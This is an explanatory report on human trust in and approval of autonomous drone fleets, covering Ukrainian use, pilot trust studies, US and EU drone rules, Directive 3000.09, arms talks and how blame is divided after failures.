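Soldiers in Ukraine have accepted some autonomy because the alternative was often to lose the drone. Electronic jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, so developers have built software that keeps the drone flying towards a target the pilot has already selected. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces had also used software from the company Swarmer at the front more than a hundred times, usually with three drones. The software divided the work among the drones,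 and a person decided whether to strike.

This is better evidence of acceptance than any demonstration flight, because the units were risking real missions. But it is evidence of reliance more than of trust, since the alternatives may have looked worse. The drones were also cheap and had nobody on board, so a failure usually harmed a unit much less than it would harm the pilot of an F-22 flying beside an autonomous jet. Makers and officials, who supply much of the public information about success rates, also have reasons to report high ones.

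Fire crews have reason to be cautious because drones share smoky airspace with low-flying aircraft. In January 2025, a privately flown drone hit a water-dropping aircraft over the Palisades fire in Los Angeles, damaging its wing and putting it out of service for several days. The accident explains why a helicopter crew might care more about whether every drone will stay out of its way than about how well a planner divides the search. It isn't evidence against coordinated fleets, since nobody had planned for that drone to be there.

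No fire or rescue service seems to have published anything like the F-16 surveys. An incident commander's decision differs from a fighter pilot's because a bad search plan mostly endangers the people waiting for rescue. Findings about pilots protecting their own lives may therefore be a poor guide to how commanders will behave.

### Why people refuse

The best-supported reason for refusing automation is that it gets in the way or does things people did not expect. Lyons and colleagues found that test pilots' trust in Auto GCAS depended mainly on its avoiding false alarms. The pilots also liked that it flew a manoeuvre they already knew. Aboard the Ribbit aircraft, an unexpected dip of the nose lowered trust even when it was safe. The Navy has drawn a similar conclusion about drone wingmen. TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen* quotes an official who wants pilots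 to be able to hold "a thorough debrief" with the machine about why it acted as it did, as they would with a human colleague.

Fear of blame is harder to document, because people seldom give it as their own reason. The pilots interviewed about an autonomous wingman did ask who would be accountable for it. Suppose a planner's searches find the missing person 80% of the time and a commander's own searches 75%. Over a hundred missions, the planner finds five more people. But after each of its 20 failures, the commander has to explain why a computer was choosing where to look, while a failed search that follows normal practice needs less explaining. A commander could reasonably refuse the better planner for that reason. Clear rules about responsibility might help, but more explanation on the screen would not help much.

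Auto GCAS largely avoids this problem, since nobody is likely to blame a pilot for being saved. Pilots may have found it easier to accept than a warning system in this respect, because it doesn't leave them with a decision they could get wrong.

Pride and professional identity also affect acceptance. Several test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that Auto GCAS would be good for other pilots but that they did not need it themselves. Some decision-makers believed that good pilots don't crash, and the researchers heard the saying that flying into the ground "weeds out the weak". Supporters responded by presenting the system as a way to improve combat ability as well as safety. Pilots also said they were more likely to trust a new technology if another pilot introduced it, rather than a manager or an engineer.

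This explanation is easy to overstate. The same test pilots mostly accepted automation that takes control without asking, so their wish to stay in charge did not outweigh how useful they found the system. The studies also didn't measure whether pilots lost skill. Loss of skill seems a more serious worry with an automated planner than with Auto GCAS, because a pilot still flies the aircraft nearly all the time, while a commander who lets the planner divide up searches will get little practice at doing it.

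A single memorable event can change opinions in either direction. One rumour held that Auto GCAS did not work because an F-16 had crashed, but that aircraft did not have the system. Other pilots believed they had flown with it when they had used something else with a similar name. The student pilot's video later improved opinions by making a rare success familiar to everyone. The 13 pilots in the CCA simulator, who saw both good and bad performance, did not generalise from one bad drone. This suggests that a striking failure damages trust most when people have little other evidence, and that the remedy is plenty of direct experience, including of the system's mistakes.

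Refusing to use automation can be as deadly as relying on it too much. *Distrust of Automation* discusses this reluctance in connection with a Black Hawk helicopter accident that killed seven US marines and four members of the Louisiana National Guard. But crews are sometimes right to refuse, and an organisation that blames every refusal on attitude will miss those cases. The early F-16 units that switched Auto GCAS off were reacting partly to real errors, and the researchers passed pilots' complaints to engineers who could fix them.

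### Acceptance without evidence

The opposite worry is that organisations will field autonomy, and their people will accept it, before anyone knows whether it works. Auto GCAS took about three decades to develop, but the YFQ-42A first flew about sixteen months after its contract award. After the October flight, General Wilsbach advised people to "test often, learn fast". The Pentagon has also announced progress in its Orchestrator challenge before publishing results.

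A programme that flies often will find problems sooner, but a handful of successful flights does not prove that its software is reliable. Software that made a serious mistake on one flight in ten would still have a 59% chance of completing five flights without making one. Auto GCAS underwent 1,670 test recoveries for a single type of manoeuvre, while a mission planner must handle a much wider range of situations.

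Pressure also affects the people who are supposed to check the autonomy. A pilot may find it awkward to keep overruling a new drone that the squadron's commanders have praised in public. Even the Melbourne light show probably put its pilot under some pressure to launch. In a war or a large fire, going without the drones is also risky, so a commander may have good reasons to accept a poorly tested planner and still be wrong about how well it works.

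High acceptance figures cannot show whether a system deserves pilots' trust, since pilots would report high trust both in a system that had proved reliable and in one with a persuasive video. Exercises such as Emerald Flag could provide better evidence if organisers planted faulty plans among the good ones and counted how many the crews caught. This would resemble the flights that set the Auto GCAS limit, in which engineers had pilots fly at the ground to learn what they would tolerate.

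## Rules on who must approve and who is responsible

A fire commander who trusts a planner still needs permission to fly the drones it directs. Aviation and military authorities grant that permission, and their rules determine who must approve a flight and who is responsible for it. Most of these rules assume that someone finalizes a plan before the aircraft fly it, so they are hard to apply to a fleet that changes its own plan.

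### One pilot, one small drone

*Part 107* of the US aviation regulations (eCFR, 2016) governs most commercial flights by drones weighing less than 55 pounds (25 kg). It forbids anyone from acting as remote pilot in command of more than one unmanned aircraft at a time. That pilot is "directly responsible" for the flight, has final authority over it, and must be able to direct the aircraft.

Three drones over a flooded valley therefore need three remote pilots, unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) waives the limit. Applicants must describe the operation completely and show that it can be done safely, but Part 107 prescribes no particular test. Rupprecht Law's *Sample 107.35 Waiver Application* reproduces an FAA example for four eight-rotor drones. The example gives the make and model of each drone, the dates and a safety explanation. The lawyer who wrote the page has obtained such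 waivers for light shows and crop spraying.

A waiver covers only the operation the applicant described. Part 107 has no rule on automatic replanning, so an applicant who wants drones to swap houses in flight would have to explain this in the request and follow any conditions the FAA attached. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the remote pilot may break any rule in Part 107 as far as needed to respond. This gives the pilot some freedom when drone B fails, but it probably wouldn't excuse a departure from the waiver that the software made by itself while the pilot was on the radio.

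Part 107 does not cover air carriers, so delivery companies that fly many more aircraft per pilot rely on other approvals. US fire services can also fly under certificates for public agencies.

### Part 108

Part 107 also requires someone to keep each drone in sight, which is impractical along 20 km of valley. The FAA can waive this requirement too, but it wants a standing rule, Part 108, for flights beyond visual line of sight. *Beyond Line of Sight* (Badgi, 2026) lists emergency response among the uses that the new rule could transform.

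Part 108 is not yet law. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the final version had been under White House review since 10 July 2026 and was still there on 8 December, a day after it was due. The FAA had published its proposal in August 2025, nearly 11 months late. The final rule may differ from the proposal, especially in its rules on when crewed aircraft must give way to drones, which private pilots' groups oppose.

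The proposal splits the remote pilot's job in two. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, an operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and security, while flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft and step in if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. The FAA, quoted in DroneXL (2025), explains that the pilot's role has shrunk as the industry relies more on technology than on human intervention.

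*The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) describes this as shifting responsibility from the individual pilot to the company. The proposal sets no general numerical limit on drones per coordinator, but it forbids the company to give coordinators more aircraft than they can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions. According to the training company Pilot Institute, the manufacturer's manual would have to state a ratio. Under the simpler kind of permit, the proposal also caps the whole fleet, for example at 100 aircraft for deliveries and 25 for public-safety work under a government contract.

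Applicants would have to give the FAA more information than under Part 107. They would submit the boundaries of the area, the approximate number of daily flights and the take-off and landing sites. They would also have to show that they have adequate radio coverage and a procedure for lost links. Manufacturers would test their aircraft against industry standards. Riskier operations would also need a safety management system and a training programme. The FAA would judge proposals to fly several drones case by case.

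The proposal deals with replanning only indirectly. Before a flight, the operator would share an "operational intent", a set of airspace blocks with start and end times. Software would compare these blocks with other drones' plans and then monitor whether each aircraft stays within its own. Suppose drone C's block runs from km 17 to km 22 of the valley and ends at minute 5, which leaves plenty of time to visit T4. When B fails and C takes over T3, C has to be at km 13 at minute 8, 4 km outside its block and three minutes after it ends. If the company had reserved the whole valley for half an hour, no reallocation would need a new block, but everyone else would have to plan around 20 km of mostly empty valley.

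### Authorisation and AI certification in Europe

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (European Commission, 2019) requires an authorisation for operations of intermediate risk. The operator supports the application with a risk assessment, and the authority has to specify the exact scope of the authorisation.

Europe has a more direct rule on changes in flight, but it applies only in U-space, which is designated airspace with digital traffic services for drones. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2021), each flight there has an authorisation with deviation thresholds, which limit how far the drone may depart from what it was cleared to do. In the text on the legal site Lexaris, operators who cannot stay within the thresholds must request a new authorisation. The service provider can also change the authorisation during the flight,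 and must tell the operator.

C's new route to T3 would probably need such a request. C finishes at T4 at minute 3, and each minute it then spends waiting for an answer would lower T3's value by 5%. In practice, the rule is more likely to affect a delivery fleet, because EU aviation law leaves firefighting and rescue flights by public bodies largely to national rules. The rule also covers only where and when a drone flies, so it would not require a request if A and C swapped houses inside airspace already cleared for both.

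The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is working out how to certify AI that works with people. Its *Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper Issue 2* (2024) sorts machine-learning systems by how they share work with the user. Level 1 systems assist a person who makes the decisions. Level 2 systems can also decide and act. At Level 2A, they follow a fixed division of work under the user's full oversight. At Level 2B, the user and the system pursue a shared goal and can redivide the work during the task. EASA left Level 3, which covers more autonomous systems, for later guidance.

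A learned planner that only proposes new allocations would probably be at Level 1, and one that carries them out while the commander watches would be at Level 2. Applicants have to define the conditions in which the system will work, show that the training data represent those conditions, and test the system on data it was not trained on. They also have to show that users get explanations they can use in the time available. They add protection, such as a monitor, against any remaining risk. The paper is guidance, and in late 2025 EASA began consulting on more formal specifications. Because the guidance is about machine learning, it would not cover a bidding planner such as CBBA, which would go through ordinary software assurance.

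Grosvenor and colleagues find that European and US guidance on AI in aviation has converged on an independent monitor, hard limits and a human who can override the AI, though they stress that this is not a single certification regime. They have an interest in this conclusion because they develop a system built on that pattern, but the run-time assurance literature supports it. As an example of the FAA's own use of AI, they cite the airspace management system it introduced in September 2026. Controllers who use the system remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

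### Directive 3000.09

The main US military rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it does not cover how a reconnaissance fleet redivides its search areas.

The 2023 version calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. During replanning, software that passes an operator's chosen target from one aircraft to another probably remains semi-autonomous, while software that adds its own target does not. Both changes could look much the same on a list of tasks.

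Developers must show through realistic testing that a weapon works as intended against an adversary who adapts. The weapon must complete engagements within a time frame and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or prompt for further input. Trained operators must be able to understand its interface, which must show them the system's status.

Senior officials must also review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. Some supervised systems that defend bases and ships are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The officials approve a type of weapon and do not see the plans for particular missions.

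For the mission itself, the directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on these weapons, the US government holds that the right level can differ between weapons and situations. It reads the phrase as requiring people to be involved in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to control it manually. This flexibility has a practical reason, since a ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond. But it leaves open whether a commander has to judge each target or whether judging the area beforehand is enough.

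The Pentagon plans to bring its scattered drone efforts under one headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a target of October 2027 for its first operations. One headquarters might interpret "appropriate" more consistently than several services do, but the milestones Vincent describes concern staffing, legal powers and the choice of a commander.

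### International talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. The talks require consensus, so one country can block an agreement. Their latest mandate was to draft elements of an instrument, without deciding in advance whether it would be binding, and to report to a review conference in November 2026. The UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross asked in 2023 for a binding treaty by 2026. As of December 2026, no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force.

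In 2021, the Red Cross proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the kinds of target and on the area, duration and scale of use, along with human supervision and the ability to intervene in time. These proposals are more specific than a requirement for "appropriate" judgment, and an engineer could build several of them into a monitor.

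The United States and China may have reached their own understanding, but its content is uncertain. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that, after the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contains that agreement. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) notes that China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", while President Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" without giving details.

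Even a written promise that humans will be "involved" would leave their role largely undefined, because the word covers both a person who approves every strike and one who draws a boundary on a map the day before.

### What a person approves when the plan can change

Suppose the commander approves the original plan for the valley, and the software reassigns T3 to drone C when drone B fails. The approval covers the new plan if the commander approved checking all four houses, but not if the commander approved only the original list of assignments. The commander may never have thought about the difference, so the organisation has to decide before take-off what approval covers.

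| What the person approves | What the fleet may change alone | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Each plan | Nothing | Little, provided the person reads the plan properly |
| An area and a time | Any route or task inside both | Which tasks come first, and what to do if conditions in the area change |
| A goal | Routes, tasks and timing | How to trade one part of the goal against another |

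Approving each plan keeps the person closest to the decision, and the delay can be shorter than it seems. When B fails, C is still a minute away from T4, which it has permission to visit in any case. If the software asks about T3 at once, the commander has that minute to think before any house loses value. But the method needs a working radio link and an operator who notices what is wrong with a plan.

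If a person approves an area and a time, the fleet can replan during a loss of contact, and a monitor can enforce the boundary. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes an example of this approach, a weapons test that became public in September 2026. A Swedish drone relied on a map that a person had drawn, but its software made the final choice of target. The wording of Directive 3000.09 leaves open whether the human judgement about places that went into the map counts as an appropriate level of human judgment.

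Such a map becomes less reliable with age because people move. If its author leaves a margin of 500 metres between the approved area and the nearest people, somebody walking at 5 km/h can cross that margin in six minutes, and a car at 50 km/h can cross it in 36 seconds. A careful approval may therefore become dangerous within minutes. A time limit helps, but the safe limit depends on how quickly people can enter the area, and a short limit brings back the need for frequent approvals.

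Approving a goal gives the fleet the most freedom, but it leaves the trade-offs to whoever set up the objective function. A commander who says "Check the houses as quickly as possible" can fairly claim to have approved the goal but not the discount rate that determines which families wait longer.

A combination seems better than any of these alone. The commander could approve a goal, an area and a time, and list the changes that need a new decision. In the valley, the fleet could swap houses freely but would need approval before dropping a house or delaying the care home by more than two minutes. The U-space thresholds work this way for airspace, as does the directive's requirement that a weapon stop or ask when it cannot keep to the commander's intentions. The list should also include a rule for when nobody answers. Carrying on with the best available plan is usually reasonable for a search,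 but a strike should stop by default.

### Who gets the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that when automated systems fail, blame tends to fall on the nearest human, who may have had little control over what happened. The title compares the operator, who absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked its airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

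The same could happen under Part 108. The flight coordinator is supposed to intervene when safety requires it, but DLA Piper (2025) reports industry objections that coordinators could give only high-level commands and could not fly the aircraft directly. The supervisor would be the "final authority", in the FAA's words, but would not normally be the person watching the drones. After a collision, investigators might find that the person watching had neither final authority nor the ability to steer. Fear of this may be one reason commanders refuse a planner.

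Defenders of individual responsibility argue that commanders have always been responsible for things they do not control in detail. A fire chief who sends a crew into a building does not choose its every step. That is true, but a crew can object to a bad order and explain afterwards what it saw. The comparison also assumes that the chief knows the crew's abilities. It applies to an automated planner only if the commander has had enough training to know where the planner fails, and the organisation has to provide that training.

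Others would put the responsibility on the company, as Part 108 largely does. The company chooses the software, the number of drones per coordinator and the hours of work, so it can prevent more accidents than a coordinator can. But responsibility could be spread so thinly among the company, the manufacturer and the data provider that nobody feels responsible. A company can also discipline its coordinator, whatever the regulation was meant to do.

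Operators are sometimes at fault too. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone and could probably have braked in time, and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly, but prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company.

The fairest approach is probably to hold each person responsible for what they could have known and changed. The pilot of the Melbourne light show can be held responsible for choosing to launch in wind close to the limit, and the manufacturer for the missing wind alarm. In the valley, the commander would be responsible for the boundary and the priorities, but not for a reassignment the fleet made within seconds while out of contact.

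By the same reasoning, the person who presses an approval button does not take on all the responsibility. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, students with the most informative display still accepted about one bad plan in five. An organisation that knows this and relies on approval as its only safeguard has accepted those mistakes in advance and should answer for them.

Handovers make it harder to decide who is responsible. A NASA white paper (2025) proposes letting crews move an aircraft from shared supervision, where several people look after many aircraft, to a dedicated pilot. If a drone hits something ten seconds after such a transfer, the new pilot may have formal control but not yet understand the situation. Cautious rules would keep the first team responsible until the new pilot confirms readiness, but an emergency may not leave enough time for that.

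Dividing responsibility this way requires a record of who decided what. Under Part 108, companies would log each flight's path and the names of the staff assigned to it. The FAA's summary of those records does not include the plans the software proposed, the plan on the screen when someone approved it, or the changes the fleet made later. Without these, an investigator could tell that C flew to T3, but not whether anyone had agreed to send it there.
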